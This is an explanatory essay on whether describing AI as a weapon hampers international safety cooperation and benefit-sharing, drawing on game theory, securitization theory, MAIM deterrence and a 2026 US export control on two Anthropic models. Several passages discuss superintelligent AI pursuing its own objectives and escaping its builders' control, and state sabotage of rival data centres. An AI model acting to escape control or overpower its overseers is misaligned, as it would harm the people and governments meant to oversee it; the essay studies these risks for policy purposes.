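# Does framing AI as a weapon close off international cooperation on AI safety and benefit-sharing?

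## What it means to call AI a weapon, and what critics say follows

Weapon framing means describing artificial intelligence (AI) in general, or its most advanced models, as a weapon or the equivalent of one. The usual comparison is with nuclear weapons, and intelligence chiefs, ministers and campaigners have all made it. According to War on the Rocks, a US magazine on defence and strategy, the nuclear analogy appears to have prevailed over more than fifty others, including electricity and the Industrial Revolution.

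Critics argue that describing AI as a weapon makes governments less likely to agree on joint safety rules or to share AI's benefits with other countries. Defenders of the framing reply that governments rarely restrain a technology before they fear it.

A frame is a description that emphasizes some features of a thing over others. "Coding assistant" and "cyberweapon" may both be fair descriptions of the same software, but people who hear only the first will think of different dangers and rules than people who hear only the second. AI is especially easy to frame in different ways because it is a dual-use technology, one with both civilian and military uses. A model that finds software flaws for engineers to repair can find the same flaws for an intruder.

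The claim also covers two outcomes. Safety cooperation means joint action by states to reduce AI risks, from incident hotlines and shared testing to binding limits. Benefit-sharing means giving other countries access to AI models, computing power, know-how or revenue. One can happen without the other. For example, a government could agree with its main rival to limit dangerous models and, for the same reason, refuse to let anyone else have them.

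### Four statements that speakers run together

People use "AI is a weapon" to make at least four different claims, and they shift from one to another. The historian Niall Ferguson combined two of these claims in the Free Press in June 2026, when he described a US-China arms race in AI and used the nuclear arms race to reason about its dangers.

In the most literal sense, calling AI a weapon means that armed forces put AI into weapons, which nobody disputes. Peter Quaranto, writing for the Kroc Institute, a peace-research centre at the University of Notre Dame, cites Israel's use of AI to find targets in Gaza and reports of AI-guided drone swarms in Ukraine. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, announced a strategy for an "'AI-first' warfighting force", with the aim of military dominance. *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026) reports that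 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called in early July 2026 for a ban on "killer robots", machines that select and attack targets without human control. According to Quaranto, more than 120 countries support a treaty on such weapons, and the United States is among the few that oppose discussing one. This dispute is about actual weapons, so it falls outside the question of framing AI as a weapon. A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover general-purpose models.

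Saying that AI gives its users weapon-like capabilities is different from calling AI itself a weapon. John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, made the capability claim on 30 June 2026 at a Washington conference of AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. He said it would be "not misplaced" to call the capabilities of the most advanced models "akin to digital nuclear weapons", according to the AFP report in The Straits Times, *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons*. His wording was more careful than the headline, since he likened what certain models can do to nuclear weapons. AFP took the remark as a tacit defence of the Trump administration's hard line on releasing powerful models, which that month had included an export control on two models from the US company Anthropic.

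Someone who says AI is as dangerous as a nuclear weapon is talking about the scale of the possible harm, which need not come from an enemy. Yvette Cooper, then Britain's foreign secretary, made such a comparison on 6 July 2026 in *Britain’s place in the new world order*, an essay for the think tank Chatham House. She wrote that states agreed on nuclear rules only after Hiroshima, and that the world must not wait for an "AI equivalent". The Next Web reported in *UK’s Cooper warns of an AI ‘Hiroshima’ and calls for global rules* that she wanted governments to settle international guardrails before the technology outpaced them.

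The remaining statement is that AI is a race to be won. In its 2024 report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. The original Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs, so the phrase evokes the bomb, but the Commission used the project as a model of national mobilisation. AI can also be framed as a race without mentioning a weapon. The investor Marc Andreessen, in an essay against AI safety regulation quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, named Chinese global dominance as the greatest risk of AI.

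Some people accept one of these statements and reject the next. Kritski and Almeida think that fear of extreme harm helped produce past arms control, including the 1972 convention against biological weapons, but that framing AI as a race with a finish line may increase the risks both sides want to avoid. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) base their case against arms control on AI's capacity to amplify a state's power. Much of the criticism concerns the word "race", and findings about that word do not necessarily apply to "weapon".

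### A rival's weapon or everyone's hazard

The sentence "AI is like a nuclear weapon" can be meant in two ways. Rival-weapon framing emphasizes what an opponent could do to us with AI, while shared-hazard framing emphasizes the harm AI could do to every side, whoever builds it.

Ratcliffe's speech leaned towards treating rivals as the danger. He accused US adversaries of trying to steal and manipulate American advances, and he ranked tracking new technologies "right up there with China" among his priorities. If that is the danger, the natural remedy is to keep the technology and deny it to others.

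In a June 2026 article in Persuasion, Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, used the nuclear comparison to argue for an international treaty prohibiting superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans. The main difference he sees is that people decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, whereas a superintelligent system would pursue its own objectives. He argues that no country therefore has an interest in building one or in another country building one. He also argues that states could check on one another because making advanced AI, like making a bomb, takes a large and traceable industrial process. Nearly all the most advanced chips come from one Taiwanese manufacturer, the machines that print them come from one Dutch company, and satellites can see the data centres. Miotti concedes that Washington has little interest in such an agreement, but answers that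 people said the same about nuclear non-proliferation.

The two versions give a state different reasons to act. In a classic arms race, one side can in theory get ahead and win. With AI, a 2023 essay in TIME argued, the winner may be the AI itself, so rushing can be the losing move. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the payoffs of racing and not racing. It argues that cooperation lowers both the dangers of the race and the chance that an opponent gains a decisive advantage, so it is a realistic prospect if the leading nations come to understand those dangers. Their leaders would have to believe that the hazard is shared, and a speech about what China might do with AI gives them little reason to.

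Actual speakers mix the versions. In the longer quotation of her Hiroshima passage that GMX printed in *Foreign Secretary Yvette Cooper warns AI poses 'Hiroshima' threat without global rules*, Cooper recalls that the world also asked what would happen if the bomb "fell into the wrong hands", presumably meaning someone else's. Miotti would use export controls and sanctions against countries outside his agreement. His treaty would be very ambitious safety cooperation, but it contains no plan for sharing the benefits of the AI that remained legal. So a speaker can support cooperation on safety without proposing any way to share AI's benefits.

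### Where the argument comes from

The argument that weapon language closes off cooperation has no clear origin, but related arguments about race language go back at least to a paper by two Cambridge researchers dated November 2017. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) warned that the race narrative could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance and could increase the risk of conflict. Paul Scharre argued in *Foreign Affairs* (2019) that the perception of a race was a greater danger to each country than falling behind, because it would prompt everyone to rush out unsafe systems.

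Tim Hwang and Alex Pascal came closer to the weapon claim in a Foreign Policy article that *Competition or Cooperation?* summarises. They traced the arms-race mentality mainly to a belief that autonomous weapons will be decisive in international conflicts. States that believe this keep their research to themselves, and everyone loses the larger gains from collaboration.

*The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, August 2024) gives a fuller causal account. Grace Werner observed that leading AI companies had moved from talking about benefiting humanity to warning less about AI's capabilities than about China getting them first. She called this securitization, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures become acceptable. The companies are addressing American officials, but Chinese leaders are listening too. If those leaders accept that whoever trails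 in AI faces permanent subjugation, they have to catch up or stop the leader, for example by disrupting the production of advanced chips. Either response confirms American fears, and cooperation gets harder with each round. Werner's remedy includes benefit-sharing through supervised access to frontier models (the most capable ones) on secure hardware and help for other countries in building their own capacity, so that rivals have less reason to fear irrelevance.

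She objects to framing AI as a weapon against rivals, but leaves room for framing it as a shared danger. In her essay, she acknowledges that she herself believes AI is too powerful for rivals to have the advantage in it, and she expects collaboration to become more plausible once the danger to the world order is clear. Both views are hard to reconcile with a blanket objection to frightening language.

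*This Former DeepMind Exec Thinks the AI Arms Race Could End in Disaster* (Khalili, 2026), a WIRED interview of 8 July 2026, reports Verity Harding's view that "casting AI as a lethal weapon risks closing the door" to the cooperation needed to make AI safe and spread its benefits evenly. Harding ran global public policy at the AI company DeepMind from 2016 to 2020 and now directs the AI & Geopolitics Project at Cambridge. The quoted wording is Khalili's paraphrase. In her own quoted answers, Harding talks mostly about the arms race and mentions only in passing that people described AI as akin to a nuclear weapon.

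Her clearest account of the mechanism is in Harding, Turobov and colleagues (2026), *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, an essay anthology that the project published a few days earlier. Leaders who believe they are in a life-or-death race and cannot see where it ends will follow the rule "don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up", she writes in a passage quoted in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. Refusing to slow down damages safety cooperation, and refusing to help others damages benefit-sharing. The economist Diane Coyle develops the second point in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026). Coyle argues that, for countries other than the United States and China, the arms-race metaphor makes the national interest in AI look like a matter of picking a side, when they would do better to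 secure their place in international supply chains.

Harding argues that calling AI a weapon "risks closing the door" to cooperation, not that it makes cooperation impossible. One treaty signed by people who talk about digital nuclear weapons would refute the stronger claim but not hers. Asked whether fierce competition necessarily undermines safe development, she told Khalili that it is possible to have both, though she doubts that the language of a race helps anybody plan.

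### The causal chain

The critics are right only if calling AI a weapon changes what leaders, officials or voters believe about it. Those beliefs must then change how states bargain and which institutions take charge of the technology. Finally, these changes must affect the agreements states sign and who gets access to it.

| Link | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Words change beliefs | People who read weapon wording see AI as more threatening, or support cooperation less, than people who read other wording about the same facts | Wording makes no difference, or its effect fades once people hear a counter-argument |
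| Beliefs change bargaining and institutions | Negotiators refuse proposals on the ground that AI is a weapon; defence and intelligence agencies take decisions that science or trade ministries used to take | Leaders who hold the weapon view open talks because of it; the same agencies stay in charge whatever leaders believe |
| Bargaining and institutions change agreements and access | Safety terms get weaker, or fewer countries can obtain models and chips, after the change and for reasons that trace back to it | Agreements and access follow trade disputes, commercial interest or military rivalry, whatever the language |

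It is hard to tell whether calling AI a weapon changes people's beliefs or reflects them. Harding says that two groups drove the shift towards civilisational rivalry: people who sincerely thought AI would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and people who found the threat of China useful for opposing regulation. The first group held the belief before using the words, and the second may not have held it at all. A transcript full of weapon talk is therefore weak evidence that the talk changed anyone's mind. Experiments that assign the wording at random avoid this problem, but they usually test members of the public rather than treaty negotiators.

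A government's beliefs about AI could make an agreement easier or harder to reach. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) lists four worries that rivals might raise about working together, even on safety: the work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the other side's strategic AI in particular, expose sensitive information, or give a hostile partner a chance to do harm. A government that sees AI as its rival's weapon has reason to weigh all four more heavily. It will also care more about relative gains, meaning how well it does compared with its rival. But a government that fears an accident on either side has more to gain from an agreement and may accept these risks to get one.

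*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that every major player professes support for "responsible AI" while the arms-race frame leaves concrete constraints "deferred, diluted, or displaced". If so, counting summits and signatures would overstate safety cooperation, and it would be better to check whether states accepted limits they would otherwise have ignored. Turobov (2026), however, argues in *Beyond the AI arms race*, an essay from Harding's own project, that many forums already align on using AI to solve common problems without demanding uniform regulation, and that Western policymakers overlook them because they watch only Washington and Beijing. If he is right, some cooperation has continued despite the race narrative, but the narrative makes it harder to notice.

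Rivalry is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. In Werner's own chronology, US trade policy turned inward from 2016, followed by American controls on semiconductors and Chinese restrictions on gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need. Governments had many reasons for those measures besides the weapon metaphor. To blame the language for a failed agreement or a refused licence, a critic has to show that the same two governments, with the same quarrel, would have acted differently if they had described AI in other terms.

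## How the description changes bargaining between rivals

Two governments that want only to be safe can still arm against each other. One builds weapons to protect itself, the other cannot tell whether they are meant for defence or attack and builds its own, and both end up poorer and no safer. John Herz called this the "security dilemma" in 1950, and its best-known treatment is Robert Jervis's 1978 article *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*. Jervis thought the problem was worst where attack is easier than defence and where outsiders cannot tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

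Advanced AI may meet both conditions, though scholars dispute the one about attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some analysts expect AI to favour attackers, for instance by helping them invent biological weapons or find an enemy's nuclear submarines. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such attempts. It is harder to dispute the paper's point that analysts cannot count AI as they count missiles or planes, and that assessments of what a model can do are often wrong. Two governments may therefore reach opposite conclusions about who is ahead. Each then has to guess at its rival's intentions, partly from the names the rival gives the technology.

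### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

Theorists describe the security dilemma with two games. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state is better off arming no matter what the other does, so both arm, even though both would prefer that neither did. In an assurance game, also called a "trust dilemma" or "stag hunt", each state prefers restraint as long as the other shows restraint, and arms only if it expects the other to arm. The name "stag hunt" comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but who will each leave to chase a hare if they suspect the others will.

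In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by breaking a promise of restraint, so the promise means little unless somebody enforces it. In an assurance game, mutual restraint is stable once each side believes in it, but so is mutual arming. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures in labour markets and AI governance, reads Jervis's 1978 article as describing a prisoner's dilemma, while Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, cite it for the assurance game. Both readings have some basis, since Jervis used both games. Calling AI a weapon could affect any of the conditions he listed as making cooperation more likely: more to gain from mutual cooperation, less to lose from cooperating alone, less to gain from exploiting a cooperator, and a stronger expectation that the other side will cooperate.

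The payoffs in such games usually measure how well each state does for itself. Realist scholars object that states also care about who gains more, because a rival may later use its larger gain to threaten them. In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), Duncan Snidal analyzed how much this concern affects cooperation. When only two states matter and each cares a great deal about the gap between them, an assurance game can turn into a prisoner's dilemma. The effect weakens quickly as more states join, because a state that refuses a good bargain with one rival falls behind the other states that accept theirs.

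Robert Powell argued in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) that states have no built-in preference for gaining more than their rivals. In his model, each state wants only to do well itself. It worries about a rival gaining more when the rival could use the extra gains to attack it without suffering too much in the war. When war would be too damaging, the same states accept unequal bargains.

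Anyone who describes AI as a rival's weapon is claiming that the rival can use what it gains from AI against us, which is Powell's condition for worrying about relative gains. Snidal's result suggests that this worry is strongest when people think of AI as a contest between Washington and Beijing alone, a habit Turobov criticises.

### A worked illustration

The numbers in the example below are invented and do not describe the real United States or China. Two states each choose either to restrain their most advanced AI projects or to race. The table shows one state's payoffs, and its rival faces the same ones.

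| | The rival restrains | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 5 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

A state does better to restrain if its rival restrains (a payoff of 5 rather than 4) and to race if its rival races (2 rather than 0), so this is an assurance game. If the state thinks its rival will restrain with probability p, its expected payoff is 5p from restraint and 4p + 2(1 − p) from racing, so restraint is at least as good when p is 2/3 or more.

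The model can also include concern for relative gains and a shared hazard. For relative gains, each state subtracts k times its rival's payoff from its own, so at k = 0.5 a point for the rival cancels half a point of its own. For the hazard, both states lose a further amount L if either races, because an accident would harm them both.

Mutual restraint is then worth 5 − 5k to each state. Racing alone is worth 4 − L, since the rival has no gains to subtract. Restraint can hold only if 5 − 5k is at least 4 − L, so k can be at most (1 + L)/5. With no shared hazard, that limit is 0.2, so a state that minds its rival's gains more than a fifth as much as it values its own will race even if it is certain the rival won't.

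Below the limit, a state still needs enough trust in its rival to restrain. If the rival restrains, restraining too leaves the state better off by 1 − 5k + L. If the rival races, restraining leaves the state worse off by 2 + 2k. L drops out of the second comparison because the rival's racing exposes both states to the accident whatever the first state does. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if p, the probability that the rival restrains, is at least (2 + 2k)/(3 − 3k + L).

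| Concern for relative gains (k) | Shared loss if anyone races (L) | Trust needed before restraint pays (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 3 | 1/3 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2/3 |
| 0.5 | 0 | Restraint never pays |

Rival-weapon framing raises k, if it changes anything, while shared-hazard framing raises L. A speech about "digital nuclear weapons" may well raise both. Starting from k = 0 and L = 0, such a speech lowers the trust that restraint requires if it raises L by more than six times as much as k, and raises that trust requirement otherwise. The six comes from the invented payoffs, but weapon language could still push either way with other numbers of the same pattern. We therefore cannot tell from theory alone whether the critics are right about safety cooperation.

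Two complications somewhat weaken the case for frightening language. First, the calculation assumes that neither state takes comfort in its rival's share of the disaster. If a state did, it would count the shared loss as only (1 − k)L, and at k = 0.5 and L = 3 the trust required would rise from 2/3 to certainty. Second, the two states may hear the same speech differently. If Washington hears a warning about accidents and Beijing hears a threat, Beijing's higher threshold determines whether they cooperate, because Washington will not restrain itself alone.

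The calculation is different for benefit-sharing. Suppose a state could license a model to its rival in a deal worth 3 to the rival and 1 to itself. It values the deal at 1 − 3k, so it refuses once k exceeds one third, whatever the value of L. Fear of a shared accident gives a state a reason to restrain dangerous projects, but no direct reason to hand over useful ones. So a speech that moved both states from k = 0 and L = 0 to k = 0.5 and L = 3 would leave the prospects for restraint unchanged but end the licensing deal.

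A frightened state might still offer its rival benefits in exchange for restraint, which is roughly what Werner proposes with supervised access to frontier models. It might also share freely with a third country whose gains do not worry it, if it does not expect the model to leak to its rival.

### Published models of the AI race

*Against racing to AGI* is a direct attempt to argue the AI race out of one game and into the other. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from what they take to be the view of those who want to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that at least matches the best humans at every kind of thinking. On that view, mutual restraint is worth 3 to each state, mutual racing 2, racing alone 4 and restraint alone 0, which is a prisoner's dilemma. They then change one payoff at a time:

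- They cut mutual racing from 2 to 1, because haste makes several kinds of catastrophe likelier. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma.
- They cut racing alone from 4 to 3, because the leader may never get far enough ahead to dominate. Competitors can steal its models, sabotage its data centres or stay only slightly behind. Racing now merely ties with restraint against a rival that restrains.
- They raise mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation brings benefits of its own. The result is an assurance game in which restraint pays if the rival will restrain with probability 1/3 or more.

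They warn readers to attend to the order of the payoffs and not to the numbers, so the 1/3 is only what their placeholders imply. The sequence of steps is more informative than that figure. Making a two-sided race more dangerous did not get the states out of the prisoner's dilemma, because each could still hope to race alone while the other held back. To help, shared-hazard language has to convince governments that a single racer endangers everyone, as Miotti argues about superintelligence. A warning that "the race" is dangerous is weaker, since a government can accept it and conclude that it should win quickly. Doubt about whether AI would be a decisive weapon removed the advantage of racing, and framing AI as a rival's weapon works against that doubt.

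Katzke and Futerman take the opposite approach. They grant that artificial superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. They argue that these same assumptions make racing self-defeating. Rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system able to overpower a superpower's armed forces could also overpower the state that built it if control failed, and the few people in charge of it could override democracy at home. They score mutual restraint at 10 for each side and mutual racing at 1. A state that holds back while its rival races gets 0, and one that races while its rival holds back gets 2, on the reading their argument requires. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees at least a 1/9 chance that its rival will.

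This result depends on the payoff of 2 for a lone victory. An official who prefers a lone American victory to any agreement with Beijing would put that payoff above 10, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think some officials could reason this way. They recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and warn that governments afraid of falling behind might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI. By their account, the physicist Arthur Compton said during the Manhattan Project that he would accept at most a three-in-a-million risk of igniting the atmosphere.

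An example from Katzke and Futerman shows why even a severe hazard may not be enough to make a government hold back. Suppose the United States puts the chance that its own superintelligence would escape control at 10 per cent. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, and it regards Chinese control and loss of control as equally bad. A government that cares only about its own survival goes ahead, despite a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity. It would hold back if it thought the Chinese risk was under 10 per cent. In this example, warnings about accidents could affect the estimate of losing control, and talk about China's ambitions could affect the estimate of the Chinese risk.

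Rendall and colleagues argue, without using a payoff matrix, that an AI race carries three risks (losing it, starting a war, and losing control of the AI). They see little sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence and quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Like Werner, they warn that the story could push China into racing.

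That is a prediction, and some of their own evidence suggests that talk of a race does not determine policy. They note that the US government has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. The three published models are also not independent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worked on two of them and draw on Katzke and Futerman in both, so the models' agreement that restraint is rational should count for less than three separate findings would.

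### Stability through threats

Hendrycks and colleagues accept the comparison between AI and weapons, but they expect a stand-off rather than the unrestrained race that critics of weapon framing often assume. They think that likening AI to electricity or the printing press understates the danger, and that nuclear, chemical and biological technology are better guides. A rival's superintelligence would threaten a state whether or not the rival kept control of it, so they expect states to disable any project that seems close to succeeding. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which either side would be destroyed if it attacked the other.

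A state would begin by spying on the rival's developers. It might then escalate to having insiders tamper with training data, launching cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, firing missiles at it. Burying a data centre to protect it would add years and enormous cost, and saboteurs could still strike during construction. If every government knows this, none has much reason to start.

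In terms of the illustration, MAIM lowers the payoff for racing alone. At k = 0.5 and L = 0, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 and racing alone is worth 4, so restraint does not hold. It would hold if sabotage lowered the payoff for racing alone by more than 1.5 on average, although the two states would be just as hostile.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this stand-off can exist without long treaty negotiations, but that keeping it stable would take a fair amount of safety cooperation. They recommend understandings that neither side will fortify its data centres, modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences, along with inspections and possibly joint off-switches. They also think the threat of sabotage would give each side leverage to demand inspections from the other. They are stricter about access, and would track advanced chips much as governments track enriched uranium, to keep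 them from terrorists and "small pariah states".

*Against racing to AGI* leaves open whether states should pursue such a regime. One problem is that better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers make dangerous systems without enormous data centres, so sabotage could delay progress but probably not stop it. Another is that AI companies may learn to protect themselves against hackers and insiders, which would leave missiles as the only credible threat. A government that wrongly believed its rival was training a forbidden system might then fire on a nuclear power. Deterrence also works only if leaders already believe that their rivals regard advanced AI as intolerable and will act on that view.

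Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over AI activity that looks harmless, though they think either might take the risk if the other's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. They expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now. They point out that this complacency makes preventive war less likely but also leads governments to underestimate the danger of losing control of AI.

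Persuading leaders that AI is a potential superweapon could therefore create the fear that deterrence depends on and draw attention to loss of control. It could also make an attack more likely by reducing the disbelief that now discourages one.

### Do the words matter, or only the interests behind them?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still hold the structural view that cooperation between rivals depends on interests and verification, and that language only reflects the result. On this view, governments that stopped calling AI a weapon would still have the same armed forces, dispute over Taiwan and uncertainty about each other's laboratories.

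Hendrycks and colleagues make a version of this argument when they reject a voluntary moratorium. They say that militaries want the capabilities a moratorium would forbid, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of secret work and continue its own. This reasoning doesn't depend on whether AI is described as a weapon.

Research on arms control supports the same conclusion. Katzke and Futerman cite Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms treaties are rare because inspections must reveal enough to prove compliance but not so much that they endanger the inspected state. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that this balance is easiest to strike when inspectors can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when the technology is not widely used across the armed forces and the economy. General-purpose AI meets neither condition, so Katzke and Futerman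 expect arms control for AI as a whole to fail. They are more hopeful about a treaty limited to superintelligence projects, which would need huge, visible data centres and could stay separate from everyday AI. If they are right, an agreement's scope matters more than its tone, although calling all AI a weapon makes a treaty covering all AI seem like the natural choice.

Bargaining between rivals depends partly on what each side believes about the other. In an assurance game, the same payoffs allow two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and mutual racing. Which one the players reach depends on their expectations, which talk can change. Experimenters can test this by having people play the same game under different names. With AI, governments must also guess at the payoffs. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so estimates of its military value and of the chance of losing control rest largely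 on argument. Rendall and colleagues note that even unjustified fears of a disarming first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis.

Nathan Paxton applies Jervis's work on misperception to American statements about AI in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit*, published on the day the American and Chinese presidents met in September 2026. According to Jervis, leaders tend to assume the worst about a rival's actions and let suspicion in one field spread to others. Prominent Americans are saying that AI may become powerful enough to end humanity and that the United States must keep its lead and lock China out. Paxton thinks Chinese leaders could take this as a threat despite American reassurances, and could even reconsider whether the United States wants biological weapons.

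His example combines words with a policy. Export controls would worry China under any description, but the words may change what China thinks the policy is for. A chip ban is harder for Beijing to see as ordinary commercial rivalry now that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that democracies should use AI to gain "robust military superiority". Katzke and Futerman cite that passage as giving China and Russia clear reason to worry.

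The strength of the reply depends on the two states' payoffs and how much they already trust each other. If each would race even against a rival certain to restrain itself, more trust won't stop them, and the sceptic is right unless something changes the payoffs. If both already trust each other far more than cooperation requires, a hostile speech does little harm. Language matters most when their trust is close to the minimum they need to cooperate.

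Even there, a government's words are weak evidence of its intentions because it can easily say things it doesn't mean. Katzke and Futerman treat a public promise of restraint as a commitment device, since a government that breaks it loses credibility, but they doubt that any realistic commitment could outweigh a threat to a state's survival. They put more trust in verification, and argue that it can work even when far from perfect if both sides have a great deal to lose from a race. A government that called AI a weapon but opened its largest data centres to inspectors would give its rival better grounds for restraint than one that softened its language but refused inspections.

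## How weapon treatment changes who decides and who gets access

As well as dealing with its rival, a government that regards AI as a weapon must decide which officials control the technology, how much to tell the public and which foreigners may use it. Securitization theory is the best-known account of how a word like "weapon" could affect those choices. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set it out in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*.

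### From a named threat to an exceptional measure

The process begins when someone with authority declares that a threat may destroy something people value, usually the state, and that normal politics is too slow to deal with it. An audience, which may be the voters, a legislature or a handful of officials, then accepts or rejects the claim. If it accepts, the government can take steps it could not otherwise justify, such as deciding in secret, suspending a right or skipping a required procedure.

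Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde call the opening declaration a "securitizing move". A minister who compares AI to the atomic bomb has made such a move, but AI is securitized only when enough listeners believe the claim and will therefore tolerate a break with the rules. The theory leaves open whether the threat is real. Its founders generally preferred to keep issues in ordinary politics, where opponents can contest a decision, but they accepted that some emergencies justify an exception.

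They also allowed for cases in which nobody needs to make a speech. A state that has long faced one kind of threat builds permanent institutions to deal with it, and their staff can act without persuading the public each time. With export controls, for example, Congress decided long ago that some technology is dangerous in foreign hands and gave the Commerce Department standing powers to withhold it. An official who wants to use those powers on an AI model only has to convince a few colleagues that the model belongs in the same category.

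If AI policy follows this pattern, we can expect security agencies to take over decisions from civilian ones, governments to keep more of their reasoning secret, foreigners to lose access, and ordinary regulation to be delayed. Most of the scholarly evidence concerns regulation, and it focuses more on framing AI as a race than as a weapon.

### Race talk and domestic regulation

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race "Regulation Sacrifice". His paper *Mutually Assured Deregulation* collects examples from American politics. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a 2025 hearing, he said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with "European-style regulations". President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order, saying its requirements threatened American technological leadership.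 Companies used the same argument to ask for specific policies. OpenAI told the government that state AI laws could undermine national security, and Google asked for a federal law that would override state rules on frontier models.

Abiri thinks this language turns a policy choice with several reasonable answers into a question of national survival, which makes leniency seem the only patriotic answer. He also thinks the sacrifice achieves very little, because the measured performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months.

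Abiri's examples show that people made the argument, but they are weaker evidence that it changed what governments did, since AI companies would want lighter rules even if China had no AI industry. A 2025 proposal in Congress comes close to a test of the argument's influence. It would have banned state AI regulation for ten years, and its supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the race to China. The House passed it, but the Senate, having heard the securitizing move in its plainest form, struck it out by 99 votes to 1. Abiri also records that leading Democrats wanted to beat China just as much as Republicans did and argued that well-designed guardrails would help.

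China's record is just as mixed. The final version of its 2023 rules on generative AI loosened regulation by dropping the draft's requirement that all such services obtain a licence in advance, but it kept security assessments, algorithm filings and strict controls on content. Abiri attributes the change to competitive pressure, though he concedes that the evidence about the government's motives is more circumstantial because Beijing deliberates in private.

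Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, make the narrower claim that talk of an arms race is lowering safety standards for military AI. In traditional safety engineering, society first decides how much risk it will accept from a particular use, and engineers must then show that the system stays below that level. Manhattan Project veteran Chauncey Starr developed this method for nuclear power and proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI developers instead test what a model can do in general, decide for themselves what risk is acceptable, and use engineering terms such as "safety case" more loosely than engineers do.

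One example is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon created to work out how to evaluate general-purpose models for defence. It ended with the Pentagon setting up a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". Commercial secrecy hides how developers built the models, and military classification hides how the armed forces use them, so outsiders can check neither.

The comparison with Starr undercuts part of the causal claim. He devised strict limits during a nuclear arms race, so a race for weapons does not loosen safety standards by itself. Something else must explain why standards are looser today, perhaps that a general-purpose model has no single use against which to set a limit, or that private companies reached the frontier before any regulator existed. Khlaaf and Myers West argue mainly from concepts and history and do not compare military programmes exposed to more race rhetoric with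 those exposed to less.

Both papers also describe the language of national security as freeing AI companies from state control, a shift of power that securitization theory would not predict. But in June 2026, the American government invoked national security to take a company's newest products off the market within hours.

### The export control of June 2026

Anthropic announced a model called Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, the company considered its hacking abilities too dangerous for public release and offered it only to about 50 partners, who would use it to strengthen their cyber defences under Project Glasswing. On 9 June Anthropic released two successors built on one underlying model: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for the general public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted Glasswing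 partners.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. The company would need an individual licence to supply either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, wherever that person was, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

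The order applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, but not to lawful permanent residents. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

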